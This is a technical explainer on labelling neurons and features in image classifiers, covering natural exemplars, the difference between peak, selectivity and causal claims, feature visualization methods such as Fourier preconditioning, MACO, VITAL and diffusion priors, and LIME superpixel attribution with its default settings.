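# Labelling neurons and features in vision networks with feature visualization and LIME superpixels

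## Units, features and what a label claims

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "quill". The classifier is a neural network that computes thousands of intermediate numbers to produce these scores. What the intermediate numbers measure was determined by training, not chosen by an engineer. A *unit* is a part of the network that produces one of these numbers, and its *activation* is the number it produces for a given image. A *label* is a word or phrase that someone uses to describe what a unit responds to, such as "feather", "dog snout" or "stripes".

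People want labels mostly so that they can check how a network works. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes tracing a hypothetical "husky" unit back to units for dog snouts, fluffy fur and snow. Snow is not part of a husky, so anyone who finds the snow unit can predict which photographs the network will misclassify. Two common aids to labelling are feature visualization, which synthesises an image that strongly activates a unit, and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which marks the regions of a photograph that activate it.

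Much of the research on labelling vision units used convolutional networks. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), dates the dominance of these networks to roughly 2012–2020. Transformers, a different design, have since taken over.

### From pixels to a class score

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Li and colleagues use a 32 × 32 pixel image as an example. A *filter* is a block of weights, here 5 × 5 × 3. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number beneath it, and adds up the products plus a constant. The sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. Sliding the filter to every position where it fits gives a 28 × 28 grid of sums, called an *activation map*. Six filters give six maps, which are stacked to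 form the input to the next layer, whose filters span all six.

Between layers, the network usually applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, show the arithmetic for a toy unit whose weights don't slide across the input. Its inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, its weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and the weighted sum is 0.666. A neighbouring unit with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a negative sum from the same inputs, so its activation is zero. Units in the first layer tend to respond to edges and colour contrasts. Deeper units respond to larger structures, such as eyes or lettering.

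A filter and its map together form a *channel*. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" to mean the whole channel and others to mean one position within the map. "Unit" covers both. A channel's activation is usually the average over all positions in its map.

The network that recurs most in this literature is ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its last convolutional stage produces 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 positions. The network averages the 49 numbers in each map, which leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph. These are the *deep features*. One last layer, the *decision layer*, turns them into class scores by weighted addition:

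$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{c,j}\, a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of deep feature $j$, $w_{c,j}$ is the weight that connects it to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. If a feature has an activation of 3 and its weight for "quill" is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the score for "quill". A final softmax step converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities.

This sum makes deep features useful to label, because each feature's contribution to each class is a single product. But ResNet-50's decision layer has just over two million weights, and every class draws on all 2,048 features, which is too many to inspect. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the deep features and replaced the decision layer with a *sparse* one. Its accuracy came close to the original's with only about 20 features per class. That is few enough to label, though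 the labels still have to be right. For the class "quill", pictures of the features seemed to them to show a "feather-like texture" and a "glass bottle" in the background.

### Natural exemplars

The easiest way to guess a unit's label is to run the network over a large set of images, called the *probe dataset*, and rank them by how strongly they activate the unit. The top-ranked images are the unit's *natural exemplars*. Someone who sees nine close-ups of plumage would label the unit "feather". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) notes that most existing automatic methods also draw their candidate labels only from highly activating images.

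But photographs contain many things at once. If a unit's exemplars all show a dog with a tennis ball, as in an example from *Learned Features*, nobody can tell whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or the pair. Wong and colleagues met the same problem when they asked crowdworkers to describe what a feature's exemplars had in common, because images of one class share several visual patterns and only some of those activate the feature. They therefore showed exemplars from more than one class side by side. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* instead pairs each exemplar with a similar image that barely activates the unit, and asks a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) what the exemplars contain that the similar images lack.

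Exemplars also depend on the probe dataset. If it contains no birds, they will never produce the label "feather", however the unit responds to birds. Nine exemplars are also only about 0.0007 per cent of ImageNet's training images. However, one can look beyond the top activations to images that excite a unit only a little. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, count this access to the whole spectrum of activations as a strength of dataset images.

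### Three things "feather" can mean

Someone who writes "feather" beside a unit may be making any of these claims:

- *The peak claim:* the images that excite the unit most show feathers.
- *The selectivity claim:* over its whole range, the unit responds to feathers and to little else.
- *The causal claim:* the unit makes the network answer "quill" because of feathers.

The peak claim and the selectivity claim are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats both the unit and the concept as functions. The unit assigns each image an activation, and the concept "feather" assigns each image a probability that it contains feathers. The peak claim compares the two functions only on the images with the highest activations, while the selectivity claim compares them on all images.

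The invented activations below, for one unit and eight photographs, satisfy the peak claim and break the selectivity claim.

| Photograph | Feathers? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Quill pen, close up | yes | 9.0 |
| Peacock's tail | yes | 8.6 |
| Parrot's wing | yes | 8.1 |
| Fern | no | 6.4 |
| Shaggy rug | no | 5.9 |
| Field of wheat | no | 5.5 |
| Penguin | yes | 0.8 |
| Red car | no | 0.3 |

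The top three images all show feathers, so the label "feathers" looks correct to a labeller who checks only those. Further down the list, the fern, the rug and the wheat activate the unit strongly without containing any feathers, and the penguin barely activates it despite having plenty. Over all eight images, the correlation between feathers and activation is only 0.33. "Fine strands" would be a better label because it fits the six photographs with high activations and excludes the sleek penguin.

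A unit that responds strongly to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*, and any one-word label for it leaves something out. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, a 2024 paper, instead describes units as weighted sums of concepts. For one unit in the last stage of ResNet-50, the weights were 2.45 for decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters and their relatives) and 1.30 for wind instruments. Another unit's sum combined coral reefs with digital clocks.

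Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the goal of a label in a way that amounts to the selectivity claim: a good label is a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation, so it should indicate which inputs give a high activation and which do not. They then point out that perhaps the most common way to check a label is to show people the highly activating inputs and ask whether the label fits. That measures

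$$P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{unit active})$$

and nothing more. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and cats only. The label "animal" passes this check with a perfect score, because every image that excites the unit does show an animal. The bears, monkeys and flamingos that leave the unit inactive never enter the calculation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same complaint about earlier crowdsourced studies: their raters never found out whether a description matched the lower activations, or whether everything that fitted the description excited the unit.

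The causal claim needs different evidence because it concerns the unit's downstream effects. A unit could respond only to feathers and still have a weight of zero for "quill", and so contribute nothing to that answer. The direct test is to intervene on the unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, states that if a feature inside a network corresponds to a concept, raising or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

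Researchers have run this test on vision networks by setting a unit's activation to zero. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment in which removing one unit labelled "snow" from a scene classifier cut its accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 per cent. Wong and colleagues found that for over 30 per cent of their sparse ImageNet model's errors, zeroing one deep feature corrected the answer.

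Results like these show that a unit affects an answer, which is half of the causal claim. The other half is what activated the unit. If the unit in the table has a weight of 0.4 for "quill", it adds 3.6 to the quill score of the quill photograph and about 2.6 to the quill score of the fern. Zeroing the unit on the quill photograph removes all 3.6, which shows that the unit supports "quill" but not that feathers activated it. Testing that would require changing the feathers in the picture and leaving the rest alone.

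### Do concepts line up with units?

Labelling units one at a time assumes that units learn disentangled concepts, so that one channel might respond to skyscrapers and another to dog snouts. *Learned Features* calls this the big hypothesis behind this line of research. The alternative is that the network represents "dog snout" as a pattern across many units, none of which is specific to snouts.

Nothing in the arithmetic of the decision layer favours the assumption. Take two deep features, $a_1$ for feathers and $a_2$ for glass, and replace them with the mixtures

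$$b_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Applying the same mixing to the weights leaves every class score unchanged. But $b_1$ now responds to both feathers and glass, and $b_2$ responds to how much one exceeds the other, so neither unit has a simple name. A network's accuracy therefore can't show whether its units correspond to concepts, and someone has to inspect the units to find out.

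*Learned Features* describes a 2017 experiment in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues mixed the 256 channels of one layer into 256 new combinations, in a way that preserved the network's performance. Fewer of the combinations than of the original channels matched a concept from a large hand-labelled collection. In the experience of Olah and colleagues, random combinations of units often look interpretable too, but less often than single units do. They also cite earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues, who found random combinations just as meaningful as single units.

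The assumption therefore holds in part. Individual units are better places to look for concepts than arbitrary mixtures, but many are still poor ones, and the layers can be far from having one unit per concept. In one late layer of VGG, another network trained on ImageNet, 193 of the 512 channels matched no concept in Bau and Zhou's collection, while 91 matched "dog".

A *direction* is a fixed mixture of units, and a layer with 2,048 units has room for at most 2,048 directions at right angles to one another. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of networks for tabular data, concludes that a network with more independent concepts than units cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the rest, so concepts often spread over several units and units often serve several concepts. For this reason, the field has shifted from single neurons towards directions, according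 to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The three claims also apply to directions, since a direction also gives one number per image.

### What a unit responds to, and where

Olah and colleagues divide the field's tools into two groups. Feature visualization is about what a unit responds to in general. It needs only the unit and returns a synthetic image. *Attribution* takes a unit and a particular photograph and returns the parts of the photograph responsible for the activation. Natural exemplars belong with the general methods, even though they are photographs, because the set as a whole represents what the unit responds to.

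A channel's activation map already gives a rough attribution. In ResNet-50 the map is a 7 × 7 grid over a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. The averaging that produces the deep feature then discards this location information. LIME switches off patches of the photograph, records how the activation changes, and fits a linear model to the results. It doesn't need an activation map, so it works on any unit that outputs a number.

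The two kinds of answer can be combined. If a unit's exemplars all show a dog with a tennis ball, and LIME marks the ball in every one, "tennis ball" becomes a much better guess than "dog". But each LIME result applies only to its own photograph, and all the photographs came from the top of the activation ranking. The label therefore describes more precisely what activates the unit most strongly. Finding out whether the unit also responds to lemons would require photographs from further down the ranking.

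## Feature visualization: synthesising an image that excites a unit

Natural exemplars can show only what the probe dataset contains. Feature visualization avoids this limit by building an image from scratch, adjusting the pixels until the unit's activation is high while the trained network stays fixed. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation also separates what causes an activation from what accompanies the cause in photographs. If a unit responds to tennis balls but not to the dogs holding them, raising its activation should produce balls without dogs.

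Without added constraints, the procedure mostly produces noise. Every practical version therefore adds assumptions about what images look like, called a *prior*. The prior also shapes the picture, so someone who labels a unit "fur" after seeing fur in the picture needs to know whether the fur came from the network or from the prior.

### The algorithm

Training a network means computing how its error changes with each weight, then adjusting the weights. Feature visualization applies the same calculation to the pixels and leaves the weights alone:

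1. Fill an image with random noise. At 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, that is 150,528 numbers.
2. Run the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each of the 150,528 numbers, how fast the activation would rise if that number rose slightly.
4. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Go back to step 2. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for most of their pictures.

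As the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) recounts, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this problem under the name activation maximization. Most later versions add a penalty, random transformations or both:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$, and $\tau$ is a small random shift, rotation or change of scale. Averaging over $\tau$ favours images that still excite the unit after these changes. The term $R(x)$ penalises images that look unlike photographs, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

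The target $a(x)$ can be any number that the network computes. If it is the value at one position in an activation map, the image needs only one instance of the pattern that excites the unit, in the patch that feeds that position. If it is a channel's average over all positions, it keeps rising as the pattern fills more of the image, which is one reason many feature visualizations show the same pattern repeated across the image.

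To visualise a class, one can maximise either its score or its softmax probability. The probability is a poor target because it can rise without any new evidence for the class. Suppose "goldfish" and "quill" are the only classes and both have a score of 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the quill score to −4 raises the goldfish probability above 0.99, even if the picture looks no more like a goldfish. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising scores, although they acknowledge that this may be because the softmax is harder to optimise through.

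The target can also combine units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes maximising the total activation of all the units that contribute to a prediction. *SALVE* (2025) applies feature visualization to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

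### A unit that is only a weighted sum

The simplest unit is a weighted sum of the pixels, $a(x) = w \cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$ for every image. Each step adds a little more of $w$, and the activation grows without limit as the image gets more intense. To get a definite answer, fix the length of $x$ at $c$. Then

$$w \cdot x = \lVert w \rVert \, c \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the weights. This is largest when the angle is zero, so the optimum is

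$$x^* = c\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

which is a scaled copy of the weights. With two pixels, weights (3, 4) and length 10, the best image is (6, 8) and its activation is 50. The image (10, 0), which puts everything into the first pixel, reaches only 30. A penalty on squared length, $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, gives $x^* = w/(2\lambda)$, the same picture at a different contrast.

For a linear unit, the network determines the whole picture except its contrast, which the length limit sets. First-layer filters in a convolutional network are linear, so their feature visualizations are pictures of the filters themselves. Deeper units aren't linear, but a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs is linear in the neighbourhood of almost any image. Each small step of gradient ascent therefore follows a local $w$, which is slightly different at the next image.

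### Why plain ascent gives noise

A picture of a unit's weights can misrepresent what the unit responds to in photographs. Suppose images vary only in the strength of a coarse blob and the strength of a one-pixel checkerboard, and a unit has a weight of 1 for the blob and 3 for the checkerboard. Across photographs, the blob's strength typically varies by 10 and the checkerboard's by 0.1, because photographs contain little detail that fine. The blob therefore changes the activation by about 10 and the checkerboard by about 0.3, so "blob" is an excellent label for the unit even though its weight for the checkerboard is larger.

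Gradient ascent increases the unit's activation regardless of what photographs contain. It adds three parts of checkerboard for every part of blob, so the image is mostly checkerboard. A strong checkerboard would excite the unit, but the image would lead a labeller to choose the wrong word for nearly every photograph.

Real units behave much like this. Olah and colleagues report that even with a carefully tuned step size, plain ascent yields images dominated by meaningless high-frequency patterns, which alternate over a few pixels. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, images with small pixel changes that make a network misclassify them. They say they don't fully understand why the patterns form, but they think part of the cause is pooling and strided convolution, in which a filter jumps several pixels at a time. These operations make the gradient larger at some pixels than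 at their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern.

The problem is worse in newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used a vision transformer to make pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and compared them with ImageNet photographs. Even with Olah and colleagues' remedies, the pictures had a much larger share of their energy in high frequencies than the photographs did. Fel and colleagues saw no such excess in older networks such as VGG.

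### What each remedy adds

Frequency penalties target the noise directly. The most common, total variation, penalises the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is largest in a checkerboard. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, and a bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges, only partly solves this.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the image that maximises $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $\exp(a(x) - \lambda R(x))$. The penalty $R(x)$ therefore acts as a prior proportional to $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$, whether or not anyone intended it as one. When $R$ is total variation, a blank image is the most probable under this prior. So if a synthesised image contains large smooth areas,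 a labeller can't tell from the image alone whether the unit responds to smooth surfaces or the penalty smoothed the image.

Transformation robustness works by cancellation. Shifting a one-pixel checkerboard sideways by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so its contribution to the invented unit changes from +3 to −3. Its average contribution over random shifts is zero, so the gradient no longer reinforces it. The blob remains because a one-pixel shift hardly changes it. For a linear unit, averaging over shifts amounts to blurring the weights. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scalings of up to 5 per cent. The prior here is that a pattern shouldn't count if its effect depends on exact alignment. Because this remedy mostly removes patterns from the image, it is less likely than the others to introduce something the unit doesn't respond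 to.

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples. Olah and colleagues optimise in Fourier space, which means they adjust the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels. They first rescale the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy in natural images. They also remove the correlations between colours. In optimisation, such a change of coordinates is called *preconditioning*.

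In the invented unit, equal-energy coordinates multiply each part of the step by the variance of that ingredient across photographs, which is 100 for the blob and 0.01 for the checkerboard. A step that was 1 part blob to 3 parts checkerboard becomes 100 parts to 0.03. The prior has therefore increased the blob's share relative to the checkerboard's by a factor of 10,000, far outweighing the network's 3 to 1 weighting towards the checkerboard. So the prior largely determines what this picture shows. That is useful here, because the blob is what changes the unit's activation on photographs.

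Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the ascent or also changes the image it ends at. Their images kept improving with exponentially more steps, so the ascent hadn't finished. However, preconditioning reduced the noise even when every other remedy was turned off.

Learned priors constrain the image most strongly. One version uses a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and optimises the list instead of the pixels. Everything the generator produces looks roughly like a photograph, so the noise disappears. But if a unit responds to barbed, feathery texture and the generator's training images contained such texture only on birds, the picture may well show a whole bird. Olah and colleagues and Fel and colleagues both object that nobody can separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study.

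The diversity term addresses the separate problem that one image may show only one of the things a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues optimise several images at once and penalise similarity between them. For each image, they tabulate which pairs of channels are active at the same positions, a summary of texture borrowed from artistic style transfer. The penalty is the cosine similarity between these tables. It helps the images show more of what the unit responds to, but it can also add unrelated details such as eyes.

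### Robust networks

A robust network is trained on adversarially perturbed images, so small changes to the pixels affect its outputs less. Fel and colleagues note that the high-frequency patterns appear less often in such networks.

The invented unit suggests why. An adversary who may change an image by a total length of 1 can move the activation by $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$, mostly through the checkerboard. Removing the checkerboard weight reduces this to 1 and barely changes the activation on photographs, where the checkerboard contributed about 0.3 against the blob's 10. Training against perturbations should therefore tend to remove this weight. The gradient then points towards the blob, and plain ascent produces a blob without any penalty.

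The image then comes almost entirely from the robust network, and the preference for coarse patterns comes from its training rather than from the visualization. A label for one of its units can't be transferred to a standard network, where units may still respond to the checkerboard.

### From 2009 to MACO

Erhan and colleagues worked on networks trained without labels. These included the deep belief network, an early design, according to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Most of the progress over the next few years came from better priors. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new penalties to make the pictures more recognisable. Olah and colleagues also date total variation and random shifts to 2015, and image generators to 2016. Their 2017 article combined Fourier coordinates with transformations to visualise every channel of GoogLeNet,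 an ImageNet classifier.

This recipe failed on larger networks. Fel and colleagues found that no number of transformations rescued it on modern designs, and suspected that the boost to low frequencies stops working when a network is very deep. Their replacement, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), makes the boost a fixed rule. Each wave in a Fourier transform has a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which sets where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases:

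$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. High-frequency noise can't build up, because the magnitudes never change. There is no $\lambda$ to tune, and random crops and added noise are the only transformations needed. Fel and colleagues chose the phases because psychophysical experiments had found people more sensitive to phase than to magnitude.

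MACO also records the gradient at each pixel during the ascent and makes the pixels with small gradients transparent. This hides areas that the optimisation barely touched, so a labeller doesn't read meaning into leftover noise.

The dataset provides the magnitudes, which are half of the numbers and are the same for every unit. Any difference between two units' pictures therefore comes from the phases, which the network determines (apart from the random start). But natural magnitudes don't guarantee a natural image, since with random phases they give something like clouds. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* therefore overstates its reason for using MACO, which is that it keeps images within the natural image distribution.

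### VITAL: matching the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) runs about 50 reference images through the network and, instead of maximising the activation, optimises a new image until its intermediate activations have the same distribution as those of the references. To visualise a class, it uses random photographs of that class as references; for a unit inside the network, it uses the image patches that excite the unit most.

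Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 1, 4 and 0 at four positions of the new image, while the references, sorted and averaged, have 0, 0, 1 and 6. VITAL pairs the values by rank, so 0 goes with 0, 1 with 0, 4 with 1, and 5 with 6. The loss is the average squared difference, here 2.75. Reducing it pushes the strongest response from 5 towards 6 and the second strongest from 4 towards 1. A pattern repeated across the image gives a channel many high values, so the loss suppresses such patterns unless the references are repetitive too. The loss doesn't depend on where the responses occur, so an object's parts can end up in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues report trouble with complex layouts such as ambulances.

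For units inside the network, VITAL also multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the target unit. Patches that excite a beak unit may often contain grass, for example, and matching their activations without this weighting would add grass to the image. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a unit's activation backwards through the network and divides it among the earlier units.

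Görgün and colleagues tested class pictures by measuring how often the network itself assigned them to the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did the same. The table gives the percentages for ResNet-50 and for ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer. "Fourier" is Olah and colleagues' parameterisation, and DeepInversion is an earlier method that combines the class score with feature statistics.

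| Images | ResNet-50, by itself | ResNet-50, by CLIP | ViT-L-16, by itself | ViT-L-16, by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 64.8 |

MACO's poor result is surprising because MACO directly maximises the class score, yet the same network classifies most of its images as something else. CLIP classifies VITAL's images about as well as it classifies photographs.

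VITAL also outperformed the other methods in a study with 58 participants. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture fitted its class name, and then how well a picture of an inner unit matched the patches that excite the unit. VITAL received many more ratings of 4 and 5 than the other methods in both tasks. Participants then described a class picture in their own words, and a text encoder scored how similar each description was to the hidden class name. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 above the others'.

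The second task favours VITAL because its loss rewards resemblance to those same patches. The third is closest to real labelling, but it covered only classes, whose names are already known. A second study, in the supplement to *VITAL*, had 42 participants answer multiple-choice questions. For nine inner units of ResNet-50, VITAL led by much less than the ratings suggest. Participants answered correctly 95.2 per cent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 per cent with MACO and 87.3 per cent with Fourier.

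The reference images strongly affect what a VITAL picture shows. In an experiment reported in the supplement, Görgün and colleagues contaminated the references for a class with 5, 10 and then 20 images from outside it. CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 66.6 per cent to 61.0, 56.2 and 47.3 per cent, but ResNet-50 still assigned over 99 per cent of them to the intended class. The network's own score therefore doesn't reveal when the references are wrong. For an inner unit, the references are natural exemplars, so a VITAL picture is largely a summary of those exemplars, filtered by relevance. It can make their common content easier to see, but it is weak independent evidence for a label that someone has already inferred from them.

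### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) replaces the noise in step 1 with a photograph $x_0$ and penalises departures from it:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(\tau(x)) - \lambda \big\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \big\rVert$$

Here $f_\ell$ denotes all activations in layer $\ell$, and both images undergo the same random crop and noise. If the penalty compares pixels, the optimisation spreads faint patterns over the whole picture. If it compares a late layer, new objects appear everywhere. With an early layer, the ascent mainly exaggerates details already in the photograph. Earlier attempts to change photographs in this way needed a robust network or a separate image generator to look convincing. Images made with this penalty also produce intermediate activations closer to those of photographs than ordinary visualizations do.

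The method suits questions about a single case, such as a misclassification. One network labelled a photograph of a barber shop "truck". Altering the photograph to raise the truck score turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. In another case, the shafts of some arrows became the blade of a chainsaw.

Almost everything in such a picture comes from the photograph, so only the changes are evidence about the unit, and they are easy to misread. When the researchers took a photograph of an iguana and raised one of the class scores that the photograph suppressed most, the result looked like a school bus, although the network had detected nothing bus-like in the iguana. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly hardly changes. The researchers therefore overlay the result with an attribution map, which hides the changes wherever the original photograph wasn't exciting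 the unit.

They also tested whether the pictures help people. Participants saw a photograph that excited a unit for an unusual reason, then chose which of two similar images would also excite it. They were right 50.3 per cent of the time with no explanation, 55.9 per cent with natural exemplars and 58.4 per cent with accentuation. Neither aid helped much, since guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The paper reports that accentuation's advantage is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but each average has a standard error of about 5 points.

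### Diffusion models as priors

The newest learned priors are diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) leaves the diffusion model (Stable Diffusion) unchanged and optimises its text prompt so that the generated images excite a chosen unit. The prompt also provides words for labelling the unit. Zhou and colleagues object that such a method can produce only images that some prompt describes. If a unit responds to a texture with no name, the search returns the closest match that a prompt can describe.

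*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses the technique to study features inside diffusion models. The optimisation starts from an image the model generated while being steered towards the feature, so the starting image already contains much of what the optimisation is meant to find.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, EnergyDPS, works without a prompt. At each denoising step it predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the activation for that prediction, and nudges the image along it. The aim is to draw samples from

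$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images and $\beta$ sets the strength of the nudge. With $\beta = 1$, raising an image's activation by 2 makes it about 7.4 times as probable relative to before. Ordinary activation maximization returns a single extreme image, whereas this returns a range of plausible ones.

For the invented unit, suppose that the blob and the checkerboard each follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the spreads given earlier. With $\beta = 0.1$, the samples have an average blob strength of 10 and an average checkerboard strength of 0.003, with the same spreads as before. The ratio is the same as in Fourier preconditioning, 100 to 0.03. The samples also vary as ordinary photographs do, so a labeller has to compare several to look past that variation.

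Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer, another prompt-based method, on a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image model trained without class labels. They took 100 features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and tuned each method to reach a similar activation. Four people and two language models rated sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 for how clearly the pictures in each set shared a meaning. The average human ratings were 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. These ratings measure whether a set of pictures suggests a concept, so a strong image prior could raise them without making the concept correct.

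In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the diffusion model with both a feature's activation and CLIP's measure of how well the image fitted a fixed text. As they strengthened the text's influence, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the pictures changed qualitatively and suggested different labels. Without the text, the diffusion model determines which of these images is produced. Zhou and colleagues accept that it may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network, as it would miss the checkerboard.

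## LIME superpixels applied to a single feature

LIME switches off patches of a real photograph and records how the output changes. This avoids the doubt that a picture synthesised from noise always leaves about what the prior contributed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME to explain the predictions of any classifier, so for images the output was a class probability. To label a unit, one records the unit's activation instead. However, LIME's settings can change which patches it highlights.

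### The algorithm

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the image version and its default settings:

1. Segment the photograph into $d$ superpixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, treats every pixel as a point with three colour coordinates and two position coordinates, and groups pixels that belong to the same dense cluster. On photographs from an ImageNet competition, it produced about 60 superpixels on average.
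2. Draw $n$ random masks (1,000 by default). A mask switches each patch on or off with equal probability.
3. For each mask, make a copy of the photograph and fill every switched-off patch with its own mean colour. A single fixed colour, such as black, is the alternative.
4. Run the network on each copy and record the output.
5. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more patches are on.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the mask.
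7. Highlight the patches with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

If mask $i$ leaves $m_i$ of the $d$ patches on, its weight in step 5 is

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{m_i/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

The bracket contains the cosine distance between this mask and the mask with every patch on. The weight is 1 for the untouched photograph, 0.87 with three-quarters of the patches on, 0.50 with half and 0.14 with a quarter.

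Step 6 is a weighted ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

Here $y_i$ is the recorded output, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if patch $j$ is on in mask $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of patch $j$. With 1,000 samples the penalty has so little effect that Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their analysis.

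The weights are meant to make the explanation *local*, meaning faithful to the network's behaviour near the original photograph. With these defaults, they do little to achieve this. Given 60 patches, about three-quarters of the masks leave between 26 and 34 of them on, and those masks all have weights between 0.39 and 0.61. Fewer than one in ten million masks leave at least 50 patches on. So the coefficients mostly describe how the network responds to photographs with about half their patches missing.

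By contrast, in the original version, Ribeiro and colleagues first draw the number of patches to keep and then choose which ones, so some masks keep nearly every patch. They fill switched-off patches with grey, measure distance with the L2 norm, and use Lasso (a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero) to pick a limited number of patches, 10 in their image example, before fitting the coefficients.

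Other software has different defaults. A package from DEEL draws 150 samples and uses Euclidean distance with a kernel width of 45. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the LIME code, draws 5,000 samples with a width of 25. If the wrapper keeps cosine distance, which can't exceed 1 between masks, a width of 25 makes all the weights practically equal. So two people who report using "LIME with default settings" may have run noticeably different procedures.

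### From a class probability to a feature

Wong and colleagues adapted LIME to interpret deep features. They took a feature's top $k$ natural exemplars from the test images, then ran LIME on each, with the feature's normalised activation as the output in step 4. To find what suppresses a feature, one can instead take the $k$ images with the lowest activations.

The rest of the algorithm stays the same. Normalising an activation, by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, divides every patch's coefficient by the same constant, so the highlight doesn't change. An activation is easier to interpret than a softmax probability, which can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

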